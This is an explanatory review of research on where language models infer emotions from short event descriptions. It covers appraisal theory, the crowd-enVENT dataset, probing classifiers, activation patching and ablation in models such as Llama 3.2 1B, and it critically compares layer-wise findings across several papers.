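# Where language models infer emotion: layers, neurons and appraisals

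## What is being looked for inside the model, and how

Emotion inference means working out which emotion a person in a described situation feels. People do it when they read a story, and large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do it too. A small body of research tries to find which parts of these networks make the inference. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains a model's output by what happens inside the network.

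A typical experiment starts from a very short story, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife." This one comes from crowd-enVENT, a collection of event descriptions that Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) introduced in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*. A researcher puts the story into a prompt that asks for the writer's emotion, and a model that gets it right produces "fear" as the next word. The story contains neither "fear" nor a synonym for it, so the model has to infer the emotion from the combination of a weapon, an attacker and a victim. Researchers try to find out in which layers, at which word and in which units this happens.

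A language model computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) first let Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, answer with any word, and its answer rarely matched the emotion that the writer had reported. They then compared only the logits of the dataset's thirteen labels and took the highest as the model's answer. In their experiments, "the model infers fear" therefore means that "fear" has a higher logit than the other twelve labels.

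### From the story to the last token

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream or hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Every layer contains two parts. The attention sublayer copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a wider inner layer (8,192 units in this model, each of them a "neuron") and then compresses it again. Both parts add their output to what was already there. For layer $l$ and position $t$:

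$$a_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attention}\big(h_{1:t}^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$m_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{FeedForward}\big(h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

The new state $h_t^{(l)}$ is the old state plus the attention output plus the feed-forward output. The equations follow Tak and colleagues, with one correction. Tak and colleagues print $h_t^{(l)}$ inside the feed-forward bracket, which must be a slip, because the layer has not computed that state yet. The equations also leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply.

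Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and a researcher can read the stream at any layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so the feed-forward sublayer at the end of the prompt cannot use the word "knife" until an attention sublayer has moved information about it to that position.

Researchers usually look at the end of the prompt. The model computes its next word from the final state at the last token, so anything it has inferred about the housemate must reach that position to affect the answer. Tak and colleagues checked this choice by examining the last five tokens of the prompt in Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the emotion signal grew steadily towards the last one. They also looked for a peak where the story itself ends, because earlier work on how models recall facts had found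 important activity at the last token of a noun phrase as well, but they saw no clear peak there.

The convention has a cost all the same. A model could register the threat at "knife" in an early layer and carry the result to the end of the prompt several layers later. Measurements at the last token would then give the time of arrival and miss the place of origin. Researchers usually name the middle layers as the site of emotion inference, and where they have measured only at the last token, that claim is safest as one about when the information becomes available for the answer. (To compare models of different sizes they often give a layer's depth, its number divided by the total: layer 8 of 16 and layer 20 of 40 both lie at depth 0.5.)

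### Inferring an emotion, expressing one, having one

A model that reads about the knife and answers "fear" is inferring an emotion, even if its tone is flat. When it writes a furious letter to a landlord on request, it is expressing anger, and it need not have worked out what anybody feels. Whether the two abilities share mechanisms has to be tested by experiment, so results about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

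The wording of papers can obscure the difference between inferring emotion and generating emotional text. In one version of their abstract, Tak and colleagues describe a way to shape "emotional text generation". In the conference version, from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they write about controlling "emotion inference" instead. The second phrase fits the experiment better, because after each intervention they measured which emotion label the model picked for someone else's story.

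Having an emotion is different from inferring one. Psychologists count a subjective feeling, changes in the body and an urge to act among the components of a person's emotion, as Troiano and colleagues note in their survey of the theories. The experiments on language models record which label the model gives, how well a classifier can recover that label from the activations, and what changes when researchers alter those activations. None of these measurements bears on whether a model feels anything.

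### Appraisals: why the same bad event can mean guilt or anger

Troiano and colleagues compare "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". Both report a death in almost the same words, but readers tend to hear relief in the first and sadness in the second because the death means something different to each speaker. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions go with a person's evaluations, or appraisals, of an event, such as whether it is pleasant, who caused it, whether the person saw it coming, and whether it helps or hinders their goals.

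Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth tested this idea in an influential 1985 study, which Ellsworth and Smith (1988) summarise in *From Appraisal to Emotion*. They asked people to recall a time when they had felt a particular emotion and to rate how they had seen the situation. The ratings for 15 emotions fell along six independent dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, human agency (whether oneself or someone else was responsible) and situational control (whether people or circumstances were in control). Almost every emotion had its own combination of ratings, though shame closely resembled guilt, and contempt closely resembled anger. Pleasantness distinguished the emotions best overall, but agency was best at distinguishing unpleasant emotions from one another, where pleasantness helped little. People saw themselves as the agent when they felt shame or guilt, and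 someone else as the agent when they felt anger, contempt or disgust.

In 1988 the two psychologists reversed the procedure. They asked 240 Stanford students to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as one for which they had felt responsible, and then to rate their emotions from 1 to 9. Students who recalled being responsible or in control themselves reported more guilt than those who recalled someone else being responsible or in control (5.00 against 2.97) and less anger (4.51 against 5.80). The two groups did not differ significantly in how unpleasant they had found the event. If my car is wrecked, for example, I will tend to feel guilty if I was driving and angry if my brother was.

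The data show only that appraisals tend to go with particular emotions. The self-blaming students still reported nearly as much anger as guilt, on a scale that also included frustration and disgust. The predictions for certainty and attention failed. A later study, *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, reports a direct exception, in which an accusation can produce guilt in people who hardly blame themselves.

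Appraisal theorists also differ on whether appraisals cause emotions. Richard Lazarus, in *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion* (1991), analysed anger, anxiety, sadness and pride through patterns of appraisal and the "core relational themes" they produce, which are roughly what the situation means for the person in it. Roseman, Spindel and Jose, who tested a causal theory of their own, counted Smith and Ellsworth among the researchers who had linked appraisals to emotions without necessarily claiming that one causes the other. The same question arises for language models. Researchers have found directions in the residual stream that track appraisals, and have steered models along them, but a model might compute who was to blame before inferring "guilt", or might infer "guilt" first and derive the blame from it.

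### The crowd-enVENT stories

Studying any of this in a network requires many short stories with known emotions and appraisals. In 2021, Troiano and colleagues collected 6,600 from 2,379 native English speakers recruited online. Each writer received one emotion and completed a sentence of the form "I felt anger when/because…" with an event from their own life. The thirteen labels were anger, boredom, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, relief, sadness, shame, surprise, trust and no emotion. Guilt and shame have 275 texts each, and the other labels have 550 each. The texts average about 20 words. When too many writers wrote about funerals and exam results, the researchers gave out lists of forbidden topics.

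The writers then rated 21 appraisals, statements such as "The event was caused by my own behavior", from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The knife story was rated 1 for pleasantness and 5 for another person's responsibility. "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", which its writer labelled as pride, was rated 5 for pleasantness and 1 for another person's responsibility. Averaged over all the texts, the ratings follow the pattern from psychology, with writers attributing anger to other people's behaviour and guilt and shame to their own. Tak and colleagues report 6,800 texts and 23 appraisals, but the dataset's creators give 6,600 and 21, as does *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), another study that used the collection.

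In a second phase, five readers per text tried to recover the emotion and the appraisals for a sample of 1,200 stories. The researchers first masked the emotion words, using rules and heuristics to replace the label, its synonyms ("furious" in an anger text) and misspelt versions with three dots, as in "I felt … going in to hospital". Troiano and colleagues describe the masking as a step in preparing these 1,200 texts for the readers, so the other 5,400 may not have been masked. Given an unmasked text such as "I felt fear when…", a model can copy the answer instead of inferring it. Masking also leaves other hints in place, such as "didn't enjoy being on the beach doing nothing" in a boredom text.

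Even so, the readers found the task hard. Tak and colleagues calculate that a reader picked the writer's label about 50% of the time, where guessing would give about 7%. Taking a majority vote of the five readers helped only somewhat. Troiano and colleagues report that the vote reached a macro-F1 of .56, while a classifier they built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on the other texts scored .59. Macro-F1 is the average across all labels of a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Some of the readers' errors were reasonable. All five chose pride for a story about buying a horse with hard-earned money, which its writer had labelled joy. Other errors occurred because the text left something out. One writer was proud of having organised an aunt's funeral, but all five readers chose sadness.

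With labels this uncertain, Tak and colleagues analysed only the stories on which a model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model. That is sensible for studying a process that works, but it means that their findings describe the clearer stories and that some emotions have few examples.

The appraisal ratings are even less precise. For individual pairs of reader and writer, the typical error (root mean square) is 1.57 points, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. When ratings are averaged by emotion, readers and writers always differ by less than a point, and Troiano and colleagues conclude that readers reconstruct appraisals successfully. The earlier *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), which used a different set of event descriptions, found that annotators rated appraisals more reliably when they knew the writer's emotion, and concluded that the description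 alone does not carry enough information.

To measure how much of an emotion the appraisals capture, Troiano and colleagues trained a classifier on the writers' own 21 ratings, without the text. It got a macro-F1 of .35, compared with .08 for random choice. Adding the ratings to the text raised the overall score only from .59 to .61, but it raised the score for guilt from .48 to .58, which is roughly what one would expect if self-blame is hard to infer from a bare description.

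People can also infer an emotion without the appraisals. All five readers answered "fear" for the hospital sentence, but their appraisal ratings were far from the writer's because the sentence could describe a planned operation, an accident or a visit. A language model may also go straight from "hospital" to "fear". A correct label is therefore no evidence that the model evaluated the event the way appraisal theory describes, and checking this requires looking at the activations.

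### What the tests can establish

Researchers use four kinds of test for this, and each supports a different claim.

A probe tests whether information about emotion is present at one place in the network. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict the emotion label from the activations there. If the classifier succeeds on stories it has not seen, the activations contain information that separates fear from pride, though the model may not use it. If the classifier fails, the information may still be present, because the usual probes are linear and miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

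Activation patching tests whether an activation is sufficient in a given context. Researchers run the model on the cobbler story, save an activation, and paste it into the same place during a run on the knife story. If the answer changes from "fear" to "pride", that activation was enough to produce "pride" even though everything before it came from the knife story. This result is less informative near the top of the network, where the residual stream at the last token already holds a nearly finished answer, so pasting it across would transfer the answer in almost any task. A successful patch of a single sublayer's output is more informative because that output is only one contribution to the stream.

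Ablation tests whether part of a model is necessary in a given context. The researcher sets an activation, a neuron or an attention head to zero or to noise, and checks whether the model can still name the emotion. Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so a wrong answer can come from general damage to the model. One alternative is random noise of the same size as the original activation. Researchers can also check for general damage by running the same ablation on an unrelated task. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because another part of the network may have supplied the same information.

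In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, such as one that tracks "someone else caused this", and checks whether the model's answers change from "guilt" to "anger". If they do, the direction can influence the answer, but the model may not rely on it when it isn't being steered. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals inside their models may merely accompany the emotion, or even result from it.

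## Reading emotion from each layer with trained classifiers

Probing requires the fewest resources of these tests, and most studies start with it. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer and plots the probes' scores against depth. Many claims about where models infer emotion were first based on these curves.

### How a layer gets its score

From an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries, a linear probe computes one score for each of $C$ emotions:

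$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ holds $d$ weights per emotion, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one constant per emotion. The probe predicts the emotion with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct emotions score as high as possible on the training stories, and the layer's result is the probe's accuracy on held-out stories. Held-out stories are essential because a probe this large can get its training stories right by memorising them. For Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 entries and thirteen labels, the probe has 26,637 weights and constants to fit from a few thousand stories.

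Tak and colleagues trained such probes on ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At every layer they probed three activations at the last token: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on the residual stream rose until layer 10 of 16 and then hardly changed. Accuracy in the other nine models also levelled off around the middle layers. Accuracy on the feed-forward output closely followed that on the residual stream, while accuracy on the attention output rose more unevenly, so these probes give little evidence about which sublayer computes the emotion.

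Tak and colleagues conclude that the model has largely determined its answer by the middle layers. They kept only stories on which the model and the writer agreed, so the label that the probe has to predict is also the model's own answer. The model computes that answer from the final residual stream by rescaling the vector, multiplying it by a matrix and comparing the results, which is nearly a linear classifier. A linear probe should therefore do well at the last layer whatever happens earlier. It is more informative that the probe does about as well at layer 10.

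### Why early layers look empty to a linear probe

Tak and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, on Llama 3.2 1B. It did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers, and both reached their best accuracy around layer 10.

The tyrant and the dog from the appraisal example show how such a gap can arise. The tyrant's death brings relief and the dog's brings sadness, but if each recovers from an illness instead, the emotions swap. Suppose an early layer records who was ill along one direction and what happened along another. A linear probe for relief gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up, so its scores $s$ must obey

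$$s(\text{tyrant, died}) + s(\text{dog, recovered}) = s(\text{tyrant, recovered}) + s(\text{dog, died})$$

The linear probe would have to make both scores on the left high and both on the right low, which is impossible. The layer contains all the necessary facts, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer. A probe with a hidden layer can give it by computing "tyrant and died" as an intermediate step. A linear probe also succeeds on a later layer if the model has computed "good news for the writer" by then and stored it along its own direction.

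A non-linear probe may thus do part of the inference itself. Its success in early layers shows that the information needed for the answer has reached the last token, but the model may not have combined it yet. The linear probe's curve shows the layer at which a weighted sum is enough to read the emotion, which is a narrower finding than where emotion "emerges". That layer matters because the model's output step needs the answer in roughly that form.

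### The same curve on other texts

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) uses about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts in seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Qwen3-32B, a language model, labelled the texts, rewrote neutral comments to add emotion, and wrote about 60,000 new ones. Many of the texts express the writer's feeling openly, so the task is closer to recognising tone than to working out how someone in a described situation felt. The labels are also noisy. One of the paper's examples, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labelled sadness.

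Their probes were non-linear, with two layers, and read the last token at five depths. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, accuracy was 14.4% at depth 0, 73.6% at 0.25, 77.6% at 0.50, 77.0% at 0.75 and 76.7% at the end. Accuracy rose more slowly in Qwen3-4B, where it was 14.3%, 63.6%, 72.1%, 79.8% and 78.8% at the same depths. LLaMA's accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher at 0.50 than at 0.75, and with five depths tested, its true peak could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

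Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained linear classifiers on all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 4,000 descriptions of situations from the EmpatheticDialogues collection, 400 for each of ten emotions, including afraid, furious, lonely and grateful. They chose the best layer by cross-validation, which means testing repeatedly on parts of the training data, and used the held-out descriptions only afterwards, so a lucky test score could not affect the choice. They selected layer 11, which scored 63.6% on the held-out descriptions, where guessing gives 10%. Layers 8 to 17 did about as well, and accuracy declined towards the final layer.

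The distance between the ten emotions' average activations, relative to the scatter within each emotion, was greatest at layer 13. The information is spread widely over the vector, since a probe still scored 60.9% even though training had set 63.4% of its weights to exactly zero.

The two studies used essentially the same Llama model and agree fairly well on the middle layers, but their results differ at the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens before any layer has processed them. Zhang and Zhong's probe was at chance there, while Bollepally and colleagues' probe reached 54.5%. The results differ because the teams read different positions. Zhang and Zhong read the last token, which is the same for every utterance because the text sits inside a fixed chat format. Until the first attention sublayer, that token's vector can't contain any information about the text. Bollepally and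 colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, so their probe received a rough summary of the words even at the embeddings. The steep rise from chance in the first quarter of Zhang and Zhong's curve is therefore partly due to the model simply copying words to the last position.

### How the prompt moves the curve

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why two earlier papers disagreed about which layers represent emotion. Tak and colleagues had placed it in the intermediate layers. By Maheswaran and Desarkar's account, Di Palma and colleagues (2025) had placed it in the early layers. Di Palma and colleagues' paper, *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, also found that the last token is not always the best place to read sentiment. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that differences in the prompts and texts explained the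 disagreement. They trained linear probes for six emotions on crowd-enVENT, Twitter posts, everyday dialogues and stories that a language model had written to evoke an emotion. They presented each text without any instruction, with an instruction to identify the emotion, or with an instruction and worked examples.

The effect was largest for the Twitter posts in Llama 3.1 8B. Without an instruction, accuracy reached 57% at layer 3 and later fell to between 51% and 55%. With the instruction, it kept rising to 81% at layer 25 of 32. On crowd-enVENT, the best score rose from 73% to 81%. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that later layers maintain and strengthen information about the emotion when the next word depends on it, and may otherwise replace it. They ruled out prompt length as the reason worked examples help. On crowd-enVENT, an instruction padded to the same length as the version with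 examples reached only 73%, compared with 82% with the examples.

Tak and colleagues had reported that the prompt's wording did not affect their curve. The two findings are compatible because all four of their templates asked the model for an emotion, giving worked examples and ending where an emotion word had to follow.

The texts matter as well. At layer 3, with no instruction, the probe already scored 89% on the stories that a model had written to evoke an emotion, but 65% on crowd-enVENT. Maheswaran and Desarkar also ran a "hidden" version of crowd-enVENT, apparently the one with masked emotion words. With the instruction, the best accuracy fell from 81% to 73%, while the curve flattened at the same layer, 15. So explicit emotion words seem to raise the score without moving the layer, at least in this model. (Stories written from the start without emotion words give a stricter test.)

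### Later peaks in reasoning models

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) searched the layers for valence (how positive or negative a text is), which is simpler than an emotion category. He ran about 50 short stories for each of eight emotions and a neutral class through a model, averaged the activations within each class, and took the direction along which the nine averages spread out most. He then tested how well this direction separated positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. In Llama 3 8B, it worked best at layer 20 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.77. Conventional models generally peaked 50% to 67% of the way through their layers, and their AUROC varied by at most 0.02 across that range. Reasoning-distilled models, which learn from the written-out reasoning of other models, peaked at 86% or later, and their AUROC was more than 0.20 lower in the middle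 layers.

The middle layers of reasoning models may still contain valence. Radwan's method finds only the largest difference between the nine averages, so if something else differs more at mid-depth, the method can miss valence that a trained probe would find. The shift could also come from the Qwen family rather than from reasoning training. The late-peaking models he names are two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek built on an earlier Qwen model. Zhang and Zhong's Qwen3-4B also peaked later than their LLaMA.

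Radwan is inconsistent about the best layer for Qwen3-8B, giving it as layer 31 in one place and layer 23 in another, with a depth of 0.86 for both. Layer 31 was the deepest layer he tested, so the real peak may be later.

### Where a curve flattens and where it peaks

The table lists the results by the depth at which accuracy levels off. Tak and colleagues and Bollepally and colleagues each name this layer themselves. In the other rows, it is the first tested layer within two percentage points (0.02 for AUROC) of the best score. Some papers count the first layer as 0 and others as 1, so a depth can be wrong by one layer, which is 0.06 of the depth of a 16-layer model.

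| Study | Model | Texts and prompt | Levels off at layer (depth) | Highest score at layer (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | crowd-enVENT, no instruction | 9 (0.28) | 16 and 18 (0.50, 0.56): 73% |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | situations, ten emotions | 8 (0.29) | 11 (0.39): 63.6% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | crowd-enVENT, instruction | 15 (0.47) | ten layers from 15 to 31: 81% |
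| Zhang and Zhong | LLaMA 3.2 3B | Reddit-style, seven classes | 14 (0.50) | 14 (0.50): 77.6% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | dialogues, instruction | 16 (0.50) | all layers from 18 to 31: 100% |
| Radwan | Llama 3 8B | SST-2, valence only | about 16 (0.50) | 20 (0.63): AUROC 0.77 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.2 1B | crowd-enVENT, instruction | 9 (0.56) | 14 and 15 (0.88, 0.94): 79% |
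| Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | crowd-enVENT, thirteen labels | 10 (0.63) | around 10 (0.63) |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | Twitter, instruction | 22 (0.69) | 25 to 27 (0.78 to 0.84): 81% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3-4B | Reddit-style, seven classes | 27 (0.75) | 27 (0.75): 79.8% |
| Radwan | Qwen3-8B | SST-2, valence only | near the end | 31 (0.86): AUROC 0.79 |

The two columns can support different conclusions about the same curve. In Llama 3.2 1B on crowd-enVENT, Maheswaran and Desarkar's probe reached 77% at layer 9 and 79% at layer 14. Going by the highest score, emotion is near the top of the network, which contradicts Tak and colleagues. But the layer where accuracy levels off matches their result to within one layer, even though the two studies used different numbers of labels and different selections of stories.

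The highest-scoring layer is not informative when many layers tie for the top score. On the dialogues, fourteen layers of Llama 3.1 8B tie at 100%, so the layer named as the peak depends on how the software breaks ties. The perfect score is also suspicious, since the 1B model never got beyond 71% on the same dialogues. Overlap between training and test dialogues is one possible cause. The levelling-off point is more stable, though it depends on the chosen tolerance and, as the Twitter posts show, on the prompt. Across the Llama models that had to name an emotion from crowd-enVENT, it lies between 0.47 and 0.63.

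### What a probe can learn by itself

A high score can come from the activations or from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. Their probes had to label words with their part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. A language model has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them has presumably memorised which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

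$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as non-linear ones and more selective, which is one reason to prefer them. Later work found problems with selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for the control task is a pure memoriser, so the task hardly resembles natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on the control task, although another comparison had suggested the opposite. Part of that score came from the activations, which contain the identity of the word.

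Control tasks are harder to apply to stories than to words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one with random labels for the inputs. In the original version, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains, every occurrence of a word keeps the same random label, so a probe can memorise which label goes with each word. Stories do not recur in this way, so if each one gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with new stories and any probe will score at chance. Bollepally and colleagues ran this check and got 10.6%. The result makes it unlikely that test answers leaked into training, but it does not show whether the probe learned the emotion task from vocabulary.

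To address that problem, they also trained a baseline classifier without a language model, using TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. It scored 54.6%, almost the same as the probe on the embeddings. The best layer adds 9 points to that, but a classifier can get the other 45 points above chance from word counts alone. This is less surprising given descriptions such as "I was pissed when I saw someone put a dent in my car door." The activations were no better than word counts for telling afraid from terrified (60.3% against 61.4%), but they were clearly better for telling furious from grateful (98.0% against 87.5%).

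The other studies include checks for different errors. When Tak and colleagues had the model repeat the first word of the story instead, the final layers mattered most. The mid-layer pattern therefore doesn't appear for every question in that format, but this test doesn't measure what their probes could learn from vocabulary. Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted a direction for each emotion from the machine-written stories and used it on crowd-enVENT to decide which of two texts showed that emotion. The directions were right 91% of the time for anger and 95% for fear, at least as accurate as directions extracted from crowd-enVENT itself (91% and 92%). Directions that reflected only the habits of one dataset would have done worse, although words like "angry" occur in both. Radwan built his valence direction without sentiment labels, and it still came close to a classifier trained on 6,920 of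 them (AUROC 0.77 against 0.83).

A better control would test for the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control for probes that predicted whether a state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when pasted into another run. States early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position, and the real probes beat them by 0.28 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B. For emotion stories, the obvious shortcut is the topic, since a probe could label funeral stories as sad and exam stories as fearful. Comparing the real probes with controls trained on emotion labels shuffled within each topic would show how much the activations reveal about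 emotion beyond the topic.

Even a probe that passes every such control may read information that the model doesn't use. In Zhang and Zhong's smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, a probe on the last layer identified 71.7% of the emotions, but the model got 51.0% right when asked directly. The model may contain information that it fails to turn into an answer, or the probe may have learned from its large training set to reproduce patterns in Qwen3-32B's labelling. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also use activation patching.

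## Swapping and deleting activations while the model reads a story

Researchers usually patch each layer or component of interest separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

### One patch, step by step

Suppose the two stories are "My dog died last week" and "My first child was born". (Tak and colleagues use both sentences as worked examples in their prompt, and patched between stories from crowd-enVENT, but the procedure is the same.)

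1. The researcher puts the dog story into a prompt that ends with "Answer:" and runs the model, which answers "sadness". During this run the researcher saves one vector, such as the attention output of layer 10 at the last token.
2. The researcher puts the child story into the same prompt and runs the model, which answers "joy".
3. The researcher runs the child story again. At layer 10, the saved vector replaces the attention output at the last token. The remaining layers then compute as usual.
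4. The researcher compares the logits of the thirteen labels. If "sadness" is now highest, the patch has succeeded. If the answer is still "joy", the patch has had too little effect. A third answer, such as "guilt", means that the patch disturbed the inference without transferring the emotion.

With $T$ for the last token and a hat for the activation saved from the dog story, the patched layer computes

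$$h_T^{(10)} = h_T^{(9)} + \hat{a}_T^{(10)} + m_T^{(10)}$$

The first term still comes entirely from the child story. The feed-forward output $m_T^{(10)}$ changes somewhat, because the model recomputes it from a stream that now includes the patched vector. A feed-forward patch replaces $m_T^{(10)}$ instead. A residual-stream patch replaces the whole sum with $\hat{h}_T^{(10)}$, which removes all the information about the child accumulated at the last token. But the child story is still available at the earlier positions, where the attention sublayers of layers 11 to 16 can read it.

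Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching can test whether an activation is necessary as well as whether it is sufficient. A swap between two stories gives some evidence on both. If the answer becomes "sadness", the dog story's activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the child story's run. If the answer only stops being "joy", the activation that the patch removed was necessary for "joy".

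### Which patches transfer the emotion

In all ten of their models, Tak and colleagues replaced last-token activations from one story with those from a story with a different emotion, patching five neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, attention patches transferred the emotion around layers 9 to 11 of 16, and feed-forward patches did so in slightly later layers. Both kinds mostly failed in the early and final layers. The other models showed the same pattern, with patches succeeding in a band of layers near the middle.

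Residual-stream patches, by contrast, had no effect in the early layers, began to work at about layer 10, and kept working up to the last layer. The late successes are poor evidence that the model processes emotion in particular layers, because a late patch transfers a nearly finished answer whatever the task. Tak and colleagues also treat these late successes as expected.

The point where the curve begins to rise is more informative. If a researcher pastes in the dog story's state at layer 5, the model still answers "joy", because later attention sublayers bring in information about the child. If the researcher pastes it in at about layer 10 or later, the model answers "sadness", even though the remaining attention sublayers could still bring in that information. The last token has therefore received most of what it needs from the story by about layer 10, but this doesn't identify which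 sublayers transferred it.

The five-layer window also shifts this curve. Overwriting the residual stream at the last token in layers 8 to 12 has the same effect as overwriting it at layer 12 alone, because the last replacement overrides the other four. Tak and colleagues describe their windows as centred on the layer they name, so a success at "layer 10" in a five-layer window shows that the layer-12 state is enough. The true rise would then come two layers later than plotted. Attention and feed-forward patches don't have this problem, because each replaces a separate contribution to the stream.

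Tak and colleagues examined Llama 3.2 1B more closely by patching 200 pairs of stories with three-layer windows. Layer 10 had the most successful transfers and the fewest unchanged answers. The researchers counted some answers as failures even though they changed to an emotion close in meaning to the intended one, so the success rate probably understates how often a patch moved the inference in the right direction.

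Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate an overall success rate, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but too few to compare emotions, for example to test whether guilt transfers as easily as fear. Thirteen labels form 156 ordered pairs of different emotions, so each combination would occur only about 1.3 times on average.

### What happens when an activation is missing

Tak and colleagues also ablated activations, once with zeros and once with random numbers scaled to the size of the original:

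$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activation and $\mathbf{r}$ is a vector of random draws from a normal distribution. The researchers then measured how often the model still gave the right emotion. They used only stories that the model had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the attention output of layer 10 alone clearly lowered accuracy, whether zeros or random numbers replaced it. Deleting outputs from several adjacent layers at once lowered accuracy most around layers 9 to 11, for both attention and feed-forward outputs. At layer 10, deleting the attention output did much more damage than deleting the feed-forward output. Beyond that depth, the model could still answer without the attention outputs and, to some extent, without the feed-forward outputs. Deleting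 the residual stream damaged the answer at every layer because it removes everything that the last token contains.

Replacing activations with zeros and with random numbers gave similar results, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of one method, but both replacements put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda usually recommend patching over ablation for a related reason. An activation holds many kinds of information, including which language the text is in and what sort of answer should follow. Ablation removes all of it, while a patch between two similar prompts changes only what differs between them.

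Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example of collateral damage. They studied how GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads copy the missing name to the end, and on intact sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the vector for the second "John", the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise hid which name occurred twice, but it also disrupted the copying mechanism. When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the input, whereas Tak and colleagues added it to later layers, but Zhang and Nanda extend their warning to ablation in general.

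A small loss of accuracy can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate for the deleted one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. For attention beyond layer 10, however, the residual-stream patches offer independent evidence. Those attention sublayers were all intact and had access to the second story, yet the model's answer matched the first.

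### Other positions, prompts and questions

The results so far come from the last token. Tak and colleagues repeated both ablations and the patching at each of the last five tokens, and only the last one had a clear critical region, again around layer 10. They also deleted a whole layer's attention outputs at every position at once. Even then, attention beyond layer 10 contributed very little, so late-layer attention doesn't seem essential at the words of the story either.

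The five tokens cover only the end of the prompt. In "My dog died last week", followed by "Answer:", they begin at about "last" or "week", so they exclude "died". The test shows that the final token matters more than its neighbours, but it doesn't show what happens at the words that describe the event.

The researchers also tried four prompt templates and varied the number of worked examples. One template used the question "What are the inferred emotions in the following contexts?", one added a list of the thirteen labels, one left the question out, and one replaced the question with "Guess the emotion." Patching succeeded in the same layers each time, but every template called for an emotion word, so these tests cover only different wordings of one format. The result might differ for a prompt that used the emotion without naming it, such as one asking what the writer is likely to do next.

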